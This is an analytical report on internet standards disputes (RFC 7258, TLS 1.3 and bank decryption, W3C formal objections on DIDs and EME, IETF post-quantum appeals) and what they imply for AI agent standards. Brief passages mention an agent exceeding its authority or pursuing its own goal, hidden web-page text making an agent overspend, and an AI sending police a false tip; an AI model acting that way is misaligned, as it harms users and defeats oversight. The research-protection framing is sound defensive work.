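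People writing IETF specifications must be able to say whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to their work and, if so, justify their design, but they don't have to add a section about it. Farrell and Tschofenig want the question asked early because changing a protocol's architecture late takes a great deal of work. They also rule out making networks unmanageable to prevent monitoring, and expect the right balance to emerge from real cases.

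If a draft makes every device send the same permanent identifier in unencrypted messages, a reviewer can cite RFC 7258 and ask why. Its authors might encrypt the identifier, replace it with a temporary one or explain why the network needs it. The RFC does not define an adequate answer, so the working group and later the steering group have to judge. But the reviewer no longer has to persuade anyone that the IETF should address mass surveillance. Working groups have also used the RFC to justify new work on security and privacy.

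RFC 7258 also applies to agent drafts. A reviewer could cite it to question the WIMSE draft's use of a single identifier for each agent, even if a hotel chain is more likely than a government to collect the data.

### What changed in the protocols

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Work on version 1.3 began in 2014, mainly because researchers had found attacks on earlier versions. The leaks had a more direct effect on one change, which was to encrypt more of the opening exchange between browser and server. In earlier versions, that exchange had revealed useful information to anyone watching.

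TLS 1.3 also removed static RSA key exchange. In that method, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's long-term public key. Anyone who records the traffic and obtains the matching private key years later can decrypt all of it. TLS 1.3 normally uses temporary Diffie–Hellman keys instead. The browser picks a random number a and sends gᵃ, the server picks b and sends gᵇ, and both compute the same secret:

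(gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ

In practice they do this in a mathematical group where working out a from gᵃ is infeasible. If both sides then discard a and b, someone who later steals the server's long-term key cannot use it to read old traffic, a property called forward secrecy. Engineers also wanted it as ordinary protection against criminals who steal keys.

The domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into network addresses, changed more. Farrell writes that before 2013 engineers had not really considered the privacy of DNS lookups. The IETF has since standardised two ways to encrypt them. Some network operators still object, because encrypted lookups make it harder to protect children online or to give police access to data. Encryption can also move control over lookups from one company to another. QUIC, which Google developed before the IETF standardised its own version, encrypts its traffic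 by default.

An attempt to encrypt MPLS, a technique for moving traffic across large networks, failed for lack of interest. Engineers already used another method, and RFC 7258 did not create demand for a second one.

### How much of the encryption was the IETF's doing

In 2013, most web traffic and most email between mail servers were unencrypted. *Pervasive Monitoring* (2013), a set of slides from that October, suggested a goal of encrypting 90% of web traffic by 2016. Ten years after the slides, Farrell wrote that more than 90% of email between mail servers was encrypted, and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in the same collection that most web traffic was too.

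The IETF deserves only part of the credit for the spread of web encryption, because websites could already use TLS in 2013. Many did not bother because they had to request, pay for and install certificates, the files that prove a site's identity. Let's Encrypt removed much of that obstacle in 2015, when it began issuing free certificates through an automated process that the IETF standardised only later. Google gave site owners another reason to switch by ranking unencrypted sites lower in its search results.

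Large companies also acted to protect themselves. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) reports that Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their own data centres after the leaks. Some network providers had been blocking email encryption, which let them insert identifiers that advertisers could use to track people. Encryption stops a network provider from doing this, but a website can still record everything its visitors do there. Web companies could therefore support encryption without losing the data they collected about their visitors.

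CircleID's *Humming an Open Internet Demise in London* (2018), a hostile commentary, attributes the campaign mainly to "zealots" and secondarily to online services that wanted unrestricted access to their customers. Commercial interests did help, but the protection was still real for people whose network providers were tracking them.

The IETF probably mattered least in getting ordinary websites to switch on encryption and most in the design of TLS 1.3 and encrypted DNS, where others had no finished standard to adopt.

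### Operators and banks push back

Network operators use unencrypted traffic to find faults, detect attacks, filter content and balance load. Kathleen Moriarty of Dell EMC and Al Morton of AT&T Labs collected these uses in RFC 8404, so that protocol designers would consider them. They did not endorse these practices, some of which the IETF had already opposed.

According to the IESG's *Document Action* (2018), the document needed two rounds of IETF-wide comment, and its authors reworked it heavily, partly to change its tone. It came out in July 2018 as an informational text, without being labeled an IETF consensus document. Operators can cite it as a list of problems, but authors writing new specifications don't have to address it as they do RFC 7258.

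The financial industry wanted a change to TLS 1.3. In September 2016 BITS, a group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the working group to delay its last call. Many banks detected fraud, malware and leaks by copying encrypted traffic inside their networks to monitoring devices that held the servers' private keys and could decrypt it. Removing static RSA would break this monitoring.

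The working group had planned the removal for years. When someone suggested bringing the companies' network staff into the discussion, Rich Salz of Akamai replied in *Re: Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that nothing had ever stopped them from joining the mailing list. Banks had far more money than any civil-society group, but they had missed the stage when the design was easier to change.

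In its request, BITS had already rejected the alternative of installing monitoring software on every machine. It said this would be much harder to maintain than a single network device, and that an employee under supervision might tamper with the software on her own computer. Engineers replied that companies could log the data on their own servers, and one said that banks tend to lock down their employees' computers anyway. Fenter (2018), in *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption*, called the monitoring "mission critical".

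One proposal was for the server to use the same b for every connection and give a copy to the monitoring devices. Anyone who has b can compute (gᵃ)ᵇ from recorded traffic, so the connections lose forward secrecy, and the browser cannot easily detect this. In July 2017 the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on visibility inside data centres, and Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split.

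*TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) then proposed an extension that both browser and server would have to accept openly. Sullivan (2017) thought an open extension would be better for civil society because researchers could measure how often companies used it, whereas they could not see a reused key.

The working group discussed the extension on 19 March 2018, and the minutes record several objections (IETF, 2018). Daniel Gillmor, the ACLU technologist, asked whether a user who agreed to share the key could know who would receive it. Another participant warned that governments might force operators to hand over keys. Moriarty suggested limiting the design to connections between servers inside a data centre, but the extension's supporters said this would not suit every company. When participants hummed to show their support or opposition,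 there was no consensus to adopt the draft.

According to EFF, BITS took the idea to ETSI, the European standards body. In late 2018 ETSI released its own variant, eTLS, which it described as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). The IETF objected in a *Liaison statement* that the name would confuse people, and by August 2019 the specification was called Enterprise Transport Security.

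The supporters of forward secrecy won at the IETF. In July, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) made TLS 1.3 compulsory for new protocols that use TLS, including agent protocols. But the banks could still decrypt traffic by using ETSI's variant of TLS 1.3, or by staying on TLS 1.2 for as long as their software allowed.

The consensus rule helped the winners a great deal. TLS 1.3 already left out static RSA, so the banks needed consensus to change that, and an even split meant they lost. They also had little to offer browser makers, who had no use for the feature. RFC 7258 may have shaped what participants thought they had to justify, but the 2018 minutes do not record anyone citing it.

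### New values or old engineering norms

Participants disagree about how much the IETF changed. Bellovin stresses continuity. In 1995, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, IETF participants agreed to standardise the best security available regardless of national policies. Tschofenig (2013) likewise described privacy work as already under way, including a discussion of encrypting the web by default.

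Farzaneh Badii, who co-wrote *Requiem for a Dream*, argues in the same 2023 collection that the leaks did not lead the IETF to adopt a human rights approach, but did remove some "technical" hesitations. Many engineers had believed that monitoring everyone all the time was too expensive to be practical. The leaks showed them otherwise, which on this account changed their estimate of the threat more than their values.

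RFC 7258 covers commercial monitoring, and Farrell thinks many advertising schemes qualify as attacks under it. Yet engineers, Farrell points out, have been much less annoyed by these schemes than by government surveillance, and many of them work for companies that collect the data. Part of the explanation for the weaker response is that no internet protocol can stop two companies from privately exchanging customer records, but that does not explain why engineers were less annoyed.

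The evidence suggests that the IETF was defending its existing norms rather than adopting new ones. Encrypted DNS is the best counterexample, because it protected data that engineers had previously neglected. But it mainly protects that data from people watching the network, and the company that answers the lookup still sees it.

### Does agent safety have the same conditions?

Four conditions helped the IETF turn against pervasive monitoring after 2013: a public shock, engineers who already agreed with the aim, large companies with a similar interest, and a short rule that people could cite afterwards.

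The Snowden documents showed that agencies were reading unencrypted traffic, and engineers knew what to do about that. Agent safety has not had a comparable shock involving its standards. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police embarrassed Anthropic but did little harm, and a better protocol would have helped the police trace the tip but would not have prevented it.

Many engineers agree with parts of the aim. At the agentproto session in Vienna, company employees raised several safety concerns without any safety group prompting them, but agreement fell far short of the near-unanimity in Vancouver.

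Identity firms can sell products that authenticate agents and issue short-lived credentials, and a company deploying agents wants to know which one made a mistake. Few companies gain from letting an independent auditor keep their logs or from checking on every request whether an agent's credential has been revoked. Safety researchers can therefore expect more help from companies with identifying agents than with stopping them, but identification is also where privacy advocates have the most reason to object.

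The short rule does not exist yet, but someone could write it now. Like RFC 7258, it could apply regardless of motive. An agent would count as exceeding its authority whether its model made an error, an attacker manipulated it or it pursued a goal of its own, so engineers would not have to agree on whether models have intentions. Authors would have to answer one question, which combines two from the agent-safety checklist: if an agent exceeds its authority, what outside the agent can stop it, and how soon? The rule would not cover harm that an agent does within its authority, and it would need IETF consensus, which took more than 1,000 emails for RFC 7258.

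The decision rule that defeated the banks would also work against safety researchers. They mostly want to add requirements to drafts, and an evenly split room would leave the text as it is. In 2013 engineers had a working encryption protocol that websites could switch on, but they have no comparable method yet for revoking authority along a whole delegation chain, so a rule that demanded one might come too early.

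## Formal objections and appeals

A participant who loses an argument in a working group can ask a higher body to review the decision. W3C calls this a formal objection and the IETF calls it an appeal. Neither requires a fee or membership, so a civil-society group can file one on the same terms as Google. Most recent objections and appeals failed, although some of the participants who filed them still got changes to a text or a rule.

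### How W3C decides a formal objection

Anyone may object to a W3C decision, "regardless of how broadly it is supported", as W3C put it when planning the current system. The decision may be to publish a specification or to charter a new group. The objector must give reasons and should propose a change that would resolve the objection.

W3C's staff, called the Team, first look for a compromise. If they fail, they send the W3C Council a report, which may recommend an outcome. Under W3C guidance, the Council may also try to find common ground. Otherwise it either overrules the objection, which leaves the decision in force, or sustains it, which cancels the decision. The Council must explain its ruling in writing.

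Until recently, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, ruled on formal objections as W3C's Director or appointed someone else to do so. In *My Formal Objection to WAI-ARIA*, van Kesteren (2011) described objecting to an accessibility specification as "really painful" and wrote that the Director typically sided with the working group. When W3C prepared to do without a Director, it considered finding a successor or electing three people, but W3C (2023) doubted that anyone else was respected enough to hold so much power and thought the staff would lack the legitimacy to rule alone. The Council that now rules on objections consists of W3C's chief executive and the members of two committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group.

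Members can also appeal a decision that followed a members' review. If 5% of their representatives support the appeal, W3C must hold a vote, as it did in 2017 over copy protection for web video. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* reports that W3C has since made it harder to win such a vote when turnout is low. Non-members can file an objection but cannot take part in this appeal.

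### The Decentralized Identifiers dispute

Most online identifiers depend on a company or registry. Google, for example, creates a Gmail address and can close the account. Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) let people and organisations create identifiers of their own, with no central registry. Redmondmag's *Decentralized Identifiers Finalized as W3C Recommendation* (2022) explains that each one is a string of text in three parts, for example:

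`did:web:travel.example`

The first part of a DID marks it as a DID, the second names a method, and the third identifies the holder within that method. A program that receives a DID looks up its DID document, which usually contains public keys. The holder can then prove control of the DID by signing something with the matching private key.

The method determines how the lookup works. With the `web` method, the program fetches the document from a website, in this case travel.example. With the `key` method, the identifier contains the public key, so no lookup is needed. Other methods keep the information on a blockchain. If a travel company's agent had a DID, a hotel could check it only with software that supported the DID's method.

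W3C's working group wrote the common format, DID Core, but its 2019 charter ruled out work on specific DID methods. When W3C asked its members to approve the format in 2021, 40 agreed, while Google, Apple and Mozilla objected. The numbers come from a letter by Manu Sporny, one of the format's main authors, which Hardman quoted on a W3C mailing list.

The companies' main complaint was that W3C was about to standardise a format without a single standard method. Google argued that DID Core was useful only with methods, which needed their own specifications, according to PortSwigger's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*. Mozilla added that developers had already registered more than 50 methods and had more reason to invent new ones than to make the existing ones work together. Downes notes that both companies also pointed out that the format allowed centralised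 methods, so a "decentralized" identifier could still depend on one company. Mozilla also objected to methods that use energy-hungry blockchains, and argued that W3C could no longer stay neutral on them.

Supporters replied that the charter had kept them from writing methods and that DID Core did not require a blockchain. IIW's *Formal Objections on the DID Spec* records that they had also met W3C's usual test of two independent implementations of each feature. Drummond Reed of the identity company Evernym had agreed to bring the work to W3C four years earlier. He thought the objections reflected misunderstandings and wrote that they had shaken his colleagues' confidence in W3C. Both sides had a point about interoperability, since the test showed that different programs could handle the same format, but a hotel could still receive a DID that its software could not look up.

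The timing of the objections caused as much anger as the arguments. Biometric Update's *Decentralized Identifiers 1.0 are now a W3C standard* reports that the three companies had rarely taken part in the working group and had not raised these points there. Some people saw the objections as an abuse of the process. The companies could have contested the charter in 2019, when adding a standard method to the group's tasks would have been easy. According to comments on W3C's *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*, Google did not respond to the charter vote, Apple abstained, and Mozilla objected, but not formally.

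The acting Director asked the Council, then an experiment, for advice. Sporny protested that people from the objecting companies sat on the Council and could help judge those companies' objections. Today a member can step aside from a case, or the other members can dismiss them from it.

In June 2022 the Director overruled all three objections after considering input from the objectors, the working group and the Technical Architecture Group (W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0*). DID Core became a W3C standard in July, about ten months after the objections. But the Director expected the group to deliver standard methods in its next period of work and to show that those methods worked together, which was much of what the companies had wanted.

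Progress on standardising DID methods has been slow. W3C later focused on revising DID Core and on a common way to look up identifiers, while the Decentralized Identity Foundation opened a group to choose methods worth standardising. By late 2026, more than four years after the ruling, no method appears to have become a W3C standard.

Formal objections are meant to stop a majority from simply ignoring a minority. In this case, the minority was the makers of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Companies can also use formal objections against public-interest work. One W3C member opposed the organisation's Privacy Principles partly on competition grounds, and the Council overruled that objection in May 2025 (Le Hégaret, 2025). If a group gets a strict rule on revocation into an agent standard, a large company may therefore formally object to it.

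### Appeals at the IETF and ballots at the OpenID Foundation

Anyone who disagrees with an IETF working group's recommendation must first discuss it with the group's chairs, according to the rule quoted in Bernstein (2025). They can then appeal to the area director, the steering group (IESG) and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), in that order. They can argue that the group did not properly consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the result. The time limit for an appeal is two months.

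The IAB can annul a decision by the steering group, which returns the matter to where it was before the decision, but it cannot approve or rewrite a document. The final appeal is to the board of the Internet Society, which hears only complaints that the IETF's rules are inadequate. Reviewers at each level choose their own procedure and can deliberate in private, provided they publish their decision and reasons. They also expect short submissions, and the IAB has warned in a statement that "egregiously verbose appeals will not be processed".

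The OpenID Foundation decides on its final texts by a member vote after a 60-day public review. Members can approve, object or abstain, and at least 20% must take part. A well-argued objection counts the same in the vote as an unexplained one, so an objector has to persuade other voters.

### Daniel J. Bernstein and post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman exchange that TLS uses to agree on keys, and attackers can record traffic now to decrypt later. ML-KEM is a newer method designed to resist such computers. In a hybrid design, browser and server run both methods and combine the two secrets:

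session key = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns two secrets, one from Diffie–Hellman and one from ML-KEM, into a key. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. A draft before the IETF's TLS working group drops the Diffie–Hellman secret and relies on ML-KEM alone.

Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed the Diffie–Hellman part of the most common hybrid, considers this a needless risk. Keeping s₁ adds only 32 bytes to the browser's opening key data, which takes 1,216 bytes in that hybrid and 1,184 with ML-KEM alone. Supporters of the draft answer that some buyers follow US government rules and want ML-KEM alone, and that a single method is simpler to build and maintain.

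The chairs declared rough consensus to adopt the draft in April 2025, and Bernstein complained the same day. In a later review for the steering group, the responsible area director, Paul Wouters, counted 23 people in favour, six against and one ambivalent (IETF, 2025). One of the six was Stephen Farrell, who had co-written the IETF's rule on pervasive monitoring. Bernstein's main appeals are set out below.

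| Filed | Heard by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | IESG | Denied, with an invitation to refile |
| October 2025 | IESG | Sent the question of consensus to the area director, who agreed with the chairs |
| October 2025 | IAB | Found no breach of process and took no action |
| April 2026 | IAB | Denied, with one criticism of the area director |

The first appeal failed largely over the form of Bernstein's complaint, which included a statement refusing the IETF some of the rights it claims to modify and republish contributions. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IETF's steering group (IESG) held that he had therefore never given the area director a valid complaint. Six months after the adoption call, no reviewer had ruled on whether there was consensus.

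In its second response, IESG (2025) recognised that this question was still open and asked the area director, Wouters, to answer it. That was the proper channel, but Bernstein had already appealed Wouters's handling of the dispute twice, and Wouters had defended the adoption to him in April. IAB (2026) found that the steering group had acted within its discretion.

Bernstein's last appeal was slightly more successful. The IAB noted that the area director's first account of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record". Opponents of the draft quoted this so often that the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026) reproduced in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. The IAB had found neither bad faith nor a lack of consensus.

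Objections inside the working group achieved more. After a last call in late 2025, the chairs found no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. Salowey (2025), in *WG Last Call*, asked the author to add text on the reasons to prefer a hybrid. The chairs held a second last call in February 2026 and a third that summer. Bernstein, in cr.yp.to (2026), compared the chairs to referees who hide the scoreboard and order a replay whenever the wrong team wins.

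In July the chairs declared rough consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), a European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure, and they declined to give details. Ivezic, a consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible result but should have publicly explained the count.

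IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments from the whole IETF by 13 August, and it is unclear whether the steering group has since approved the draft. If approved, the draft would be an informational document, and its methods are labelled to show that the IETF makes no statement on their suitability. The hybrids, by contrast, are now an IETF standard, RFC 10024, and the most common one is marked as recommended (Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026)).

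Bernstein also alleges that the reviewers have conflicts of interest. He writes in *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026) that employees of defence contractors form a majority of the IAB. He counts Google, Cisco and Comcast as defence contractors, so the label covers much of the technology industry and is weak evidence that the NSA influenced the rulings. His complaint about the appeal route is stronger, because the people who hear appeals at every level come from a fairly small professional circle. He took the matter to the Internet Society in December 2025, and its board planned to discuss in July 2026 how to handle it.

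### What a lost objection achieves

W3C lists ten formal Council cases. The Council overruled the objection in five and upheld it in one, which concerned a plan to declare a phone vibration specification obsolete. In three others, the potential Council members unanimously adopted the Team's recommendation without a full Council, and in the last they left the decision to the chief executive. The list leaves out objections that the Team settled earlier, and objectors are most likely to have won compromises in those cases. None of Bernstein's four appeals overturned the adoption, but four are too few to give a success rate for the IETF.

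An objector can lose a case and still influence the rules. In February 2026 somebody objected that W3C's Digital Credentials API relied on an ISO/IEC standard for mobile driving licences that people have to pay to read. The Council unanimously let the reference stand, because removing it would have excluded many government credentials and might have pushed developers towards less secure methods. But W3C (2026) agreed that paywalled references make a standard harder to review and implement, and called this one a narrow exception. It recommended that any group wanting another exception explain why it needs the document and who would be unable to review or implement the result. The objection may therefore have made future standards easier to review, including for small non-profits.

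Delay is harder to attribute to appeals. The TLS draft took 15 months to get from the adoption call to the IETF-wide last call, mainly because the chairs repeated the working group's last call. The changes to its text also came from comments. One critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said that a later version had resolved his technical objections. Even a successful appeal would not have removed the method from products, since several already supported it.

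The W3C and the IETF both keep written records of objections and appeals, but these are not always public. In January 2022, Orie Steele (2022) pointed out that only W3C members could read the W3C's summary of the DID objections. The W3C Council's reports are now public, and the IETF publishes appeals along with the responses. Later objectors can cite these documents, as the draft's opponents cited the IAB's criticism.

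Formal objections can badly damage goodwill. During the third last call, the chairs placed Bernstein under moderation, which could delay his messages by up to two business days. An opponent of the draft wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) that the stated reason was a copyright footnote. Someone replying there accused Bernstein and his "acolytes" of having "poisoned the debate", and added that chairs were free to ignore dozens of people who joined in July just to oppose the draft. A campaign that recruits newcomers for a last call may therefore annoy regular participants without affecting the result.

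Supporters of a draft can also threaten to appeal. When the IESG approved a related draft on post-quantum signatures in July 2026, its announcement mentioned private threats to appeal if the document was not published. The IESG had also rejected an appeal against publication because the appeal included a notice about derivative works. Public-interest groups can avoid this by checking the submission rules before writing an appeal.

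### Defects in the agent drafts that could justify an appeal

The single identifier in the WIMSE authentication draft offers the best grounds for a formal objection, because a reviewer can challenge it under RFC 7258, the rule on pervasive monitoring. If the group sent the draft forward without answering the objection, the reviewer could appeal because the group had not considered it. The reviewer would have a much weaker appeal if the group had answered and the reviewer simply disliked the answer.

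The draft has no rule to stop new tokens from outliving the tokens they replace. This might count as a serious technical mistake, since agents could extend revoked authority by passing it along. Demonstrating the problem with working software would strengthen an appeal. The authors could reply that the draft already recommends short-lived credentials and is only informational, and a reviewer might well accept that as a reasonable judgment.

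In July a participant objected that the draft conflated definitions. If nobody has fixed the definitions or replied to the objection by last call, that would also be a fair reason to appeal.

The missing shutdown contact and the lack of a way to undo an agent's actions are poor grounds for a formal objection, because objecting to either amounts to requesting a new feature. Someone who wants these features needs to win support for them in the group or get them into a charter.

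At W3C, the first important decision on agent protocols would be the charter of a working group. If the charter left out revocation, a safety researcher with no W3C membership could file a formal objection and propose a sentence to add it.

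## The Encrypted Media Extensions dispute and the EFF's resignation from W3C

EFF used nearly every procedure open to a W3C member in a four-year dispute over copy protection for web video. It objected to the work, offered a compromise, forced a members' vote, and resigned after losing that vote.

### What EME does

Streaming services use digital rights management (DRM), software that stops people from copying films. Browsers once needed plug-ins such as Flash or Silverlight to play protected video. In February 2012 several W3C members proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) to replace those plug-ins, according to a W3C factsheet (2016).

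When someone presses play, the web page uses EME to find out which decryption modules the browser has. The chosen module generates a key request, which the page sends to the streaming company's licence server. The page then passes the reply back to the module, which decrypts the film and enforces the company's rules. EME standardises these messages but not the module, which is usually closed software from a company such as Google or Microsoft. W3C therefore insisted that EME was not itself DRM. Critics thought this made little difference, since commercial films would not play without a closed module.

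They worried mainly about Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to bypass DRM even for a lawful purpose. Many other countries have similar laws. EFF collected statements that researchers had made to the US Copyright Office about the law's effects. Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with diabetes, had followed a lawyer's advice not to test insulin pumps, and injected insulin by hand because he considered an untested pump too dangerous. EME would make the same law apply to software in browsers that billions of people use.

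EME also posed a problem for accessibility advocates. It allowed captions and warnings, but somebody had to produce them. EFF gave the example of a program that scans Netflix's films for flashing lights that could trigger epileptic seizures. People could not check every film by hand, but the program would have to bypass the DRM to do it.

### From a broad objection to a narrow covenant

In 2013 EFF moved from invited expert to full member to challenge W3C's DRM work, and in May it filed a formal objection. In September Tim Berners-Lee, then W3C's Director, ruled that protected video was within the HTML working group's scope.

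EFF offered its compromise in January 2016, when the charter of the group then writing EME was about to expire. It would stop opposing EME if everyone in the group signed a covenant modelled on W3C's patent policy, under which members promise not to enforce their patents against people who implement W3C standards. Participants would irrevocably promise not to sue under anti-circumvention laws over:

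- bypassing any implementation of the specification;
- publishing an implementation that did not comply with it;
- disclosing a vulnerability in the specification or an implementation.

Companies could still sue for copyright infringement under the covenant. In a letter to members, EFF wrote that it had surveyed US anti-circumvention cases and that every one could still have gone ahead on other grounds.

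W3C reported that, after several months of discussion, the large majority of members did not want the covenant. EFF wrote that DRM's supporters had walked away from the talks. Outsiders cannot check either version because the discussions were confidential. Berners-Lee let the group continue without a covenant. Cory Doctorow, the writer who represented EFF at W3C, then asked the group to adopt one before it finished EME. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, replied that the charter did not cover the subject.

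EFF objected to the whole EME project early on, but it didn't propose the covenant until almost four years after companies proposed EME. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* reports that all the major browsers had EME by 2016. The covenant might have had a better chance in 2013, when W3C was still deciding whether to take on the work.

### Two attempts at a middle way

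W3C's staff offered voluntary guidelines instead. Their March 2017 template invited companies to promise not to sue researchers who reported flaws under certain conditions, such as delaying publication, usually by no more than 90 days. W3C could not enforce the template. W3C's Technical Architecture Group found the guidelines useful but insufficient. Beeman (2017), writing for that group, pointed out that they covered accidental flaws, which a company would want to fix, but would hardly help a researcher who caught a company stealing users' data.

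In June, Joseph Lorenzo Hall of CDT proposed a binding covenant that would protect only privacy and security researchers. Hall thought that spring's review had drawn 23 objections to EME, enough to show substantial support for some kind of covenant. Doctorow welcomed the proposal as a real compromise but wrote that EFF "can't support this", because it left out accessibility and competing products. Mark Watson of Netflix had nothing new to say (the W3C thread *Re: A potential compromise on EME?*). W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, concluded that neither side supported the proposal.

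EFF later blamed Netflix and Jaffe for the proposal's failure and did not mention its own refusal. Netflix might well have refused anyway, but EFF passed up a chance to put it in the position of rejecting protection for only security researchers, which would have been much harder to defend in public.

### The vote and the resignation

Berners-Lee approved EME on 6 July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorted the objections into seven groups and answered each. It overruled the request for a covenant on the grounds that a minority of members should not block work that the group's charter had authorised. In response to some objections, the editors gathered the restrictions on decryption modules into one section and clarified how captions and similar material would reach users.

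EFF appealed, and more than 5% of members supported its request for a vote. EFF wanted members to decide whether W3C should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. The ballot that Mercier (2017) announced for W3C instead asked them to approve or reject the decision to publish. A member who wanted both EME and a covenant therefore had to vote against EME to support the covenant.

W3C (2017) confirmed on 18 September that 108 members had supported the decision, 57 had opposed it and 20 had abstained. This meant 40% of W3C's 463 members took part, which Jaffe called the highest share he could remember, according to The Outline's *Netflix, Microsoft, and Google just quietly changed how the web works*. About a third of those who took a side opposed the Director. To win, the opponents would have needed 26 of his supporters to switch.

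W3C published EME as a standard the same day, and EFF resigned. In its resignation letter, EFF accused W3C's leaders of letting a core of large companies impose its will on everyone else.

### The case for EME

In W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, Berners-Lee argued that W3C had no power to forbid DRM. He said that if W3C refused to work on EME, browser makers would build it elsewhere, or film companies would move their viewers to apps. An app can record which parts of a film someone watches and may access other data, such as a calendar, whereas sandboxing the decryption module in a browser limits what it can read or send.

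Berners-Lee conceded that the specification did not define the sandbox, although Firefox and Chrome had one. The final text set rules for the module, such as not contacting the network by itself, but W3C admitted that it could not technically enforce complete protection. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reluctantly adopted EME because it could not change the industry alone.

These are good reasons to prefer EME to plug-ins, but they don't count against the covenant. If the sandbox makes EME safer, researchers need to be able to test it without risking a lawsuit. Berners-Lee, who personally criticised section 1201, made a more relevant objection to the covenant, that EME provided little leverage and the companies in the group were not the most likely to sue. EFF had already answered the second point. Companies that make DRM can often sue more easily than film studios, and several were W3C members.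 The patent policy also helps developers even though the most aggressive patent owners never join W3C.

EFF also thought W3C had some leverage, because many patents cover DRM and W3C's policy would protect companies that implemented EME from patent claims. But browser makers had shipped EME without waiting for that protection, so they probably had little need for W3C's approval.

### What changed afterwards

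By resigning, EFF gave up its vote, its right to support members' appeals and its access to their confidential discussions. It could still comment publicly and file formal objections. The resignation drew press attention, and Jaffe told *The Outline* that no member had left in protest before. But the resignation came too late to affect EME and apparently won no concessions.

The critics had more effect while they were inside W3C. Jaffe, W3C's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections on the EME debate* that they had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility. He had an obvious interest in saying that the process worked, but the changes in the July text partly support his claim.

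W3C has not adopted the covenant. In January 2017, it suggested that its guidelines for protecting researchers might one day become a condition of joining a working group. The latest version of those guidelines, *W3C Standards Vulnerability Disclosure & Handling Process and Policy* (Onofri and Lumini, 2026), instead explains how to report a flaw in a W3C specification and promises an acknowledgement within three business days. The draft excludes flaws in software that implements a specification, which are the flaws researchers feared being sued over.

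W3C is still developing EME and published a new draft in July 2026. According to W3C's *Media WG* (2026), reviewers of the group's charter worried that new features might upset a "delicate balance" and create new barriers to media. The group discussed adding a note that it would not loosen existing requirements, and it had also completed a security and privacy questionnaire. The old objections evidently still influence the work, except on the question of lawsuits.

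US researchers have gained some legal protection from the Copyright Office rather than from W3C. The office granted an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015, broadened it in 2018 and renewed it in 2021 and 2024. The exemption must be renewed every three years and does not apply abroad. EFF also helped researchers challenge section 1201 on free-speech grounds, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in August 2024.

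EFF has continued to work on web standards from outside W3C. It backed Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell a person's data, which W3C's Privacy Working Group later took up. It also signed the "No Phone Home" statement on digital identity. W3C's *Privacy Working Group* page lists CDT as a participant, but not EFF.

### When to stay, object or leave

CDT and EFF both formally objected to EME and lost. Hall, writing CDT's objection, also asked W3C to promise that DRM would not spread to text and images. CDT stayed in W3C and still helps to write privacy standards. EFF had become a full member mainly to fight DRM, so it had less reason to remain once that fight was over, and it resigned. Two organisations are too few to show which choice achieved more.

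Staying makes sense when a standards body has other decisions ahead that a group cares about and can influence. For instance, a safety group that lost an argument over agents' identifiers might win one over revocation a few months later. Its specialist would already know the editors and would lose much of that advantage by leaving.

A formal objection is worth filing when a group can name a specific change and would benefit from a written answer even if it lost. The EME objectors got clearer security requirements this way. The group should also decide in advance what smaller concession it would accept, since EFF had no good answer when CDT offered one.

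Leaving makes sense when a group expects to lose the remaining decisions too, or can use its time and money better elsewhere. It may also be right if the group's name is making a bad process look legitimate. A threat to leave works as a bargaining tool only if it comes before the decision and the body cares about losing the group. EFF was one of 463 members. If all 57 opponents had threatened to resign together, W3C would have faced losing 12% of its members, though many of the 57 probably had other reasons to stay. A little-known safety group with one specialist would gain almost nothing from a public resignation, because few people would notice.

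### A covenant for people who test agents

Researchers who study AI agents would need different protection than EFF's proposed covenant offered. They might test whether hidden text on a web page can make an agent overspend, or whether an agent can keep booking hotels after it has been revoked. A company could respond by closing the researcher's account, or by suing for breach of its terms of service or under computer-misuse laws, and the covenant would not have prevented any of these responses. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, finding that the obstacles came mainly from platforms' control over access and not from section 1201.

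An agent covenant would therefore have to cover contract claims, computer-misuse laws and account bans as well as anti-circumvention law. It would also have to protect researchers who expose deliberate misconduct, the gap that the Technical Architecture Group found in W3C's guidelines. A first draft might read:

> Each participant irrevocably promises not to sue anyone, seek their prosecution, or close their account for testing an implementation of this specification in good faith or for publishing what the test found. This applies whether the fault was accidental or deliberate. Testers must use their own accounts and data, or those of people who have agreed. They must avoid harm to others, stop once they have shown the fault, and give the company up to 90 days to respond before publishing.

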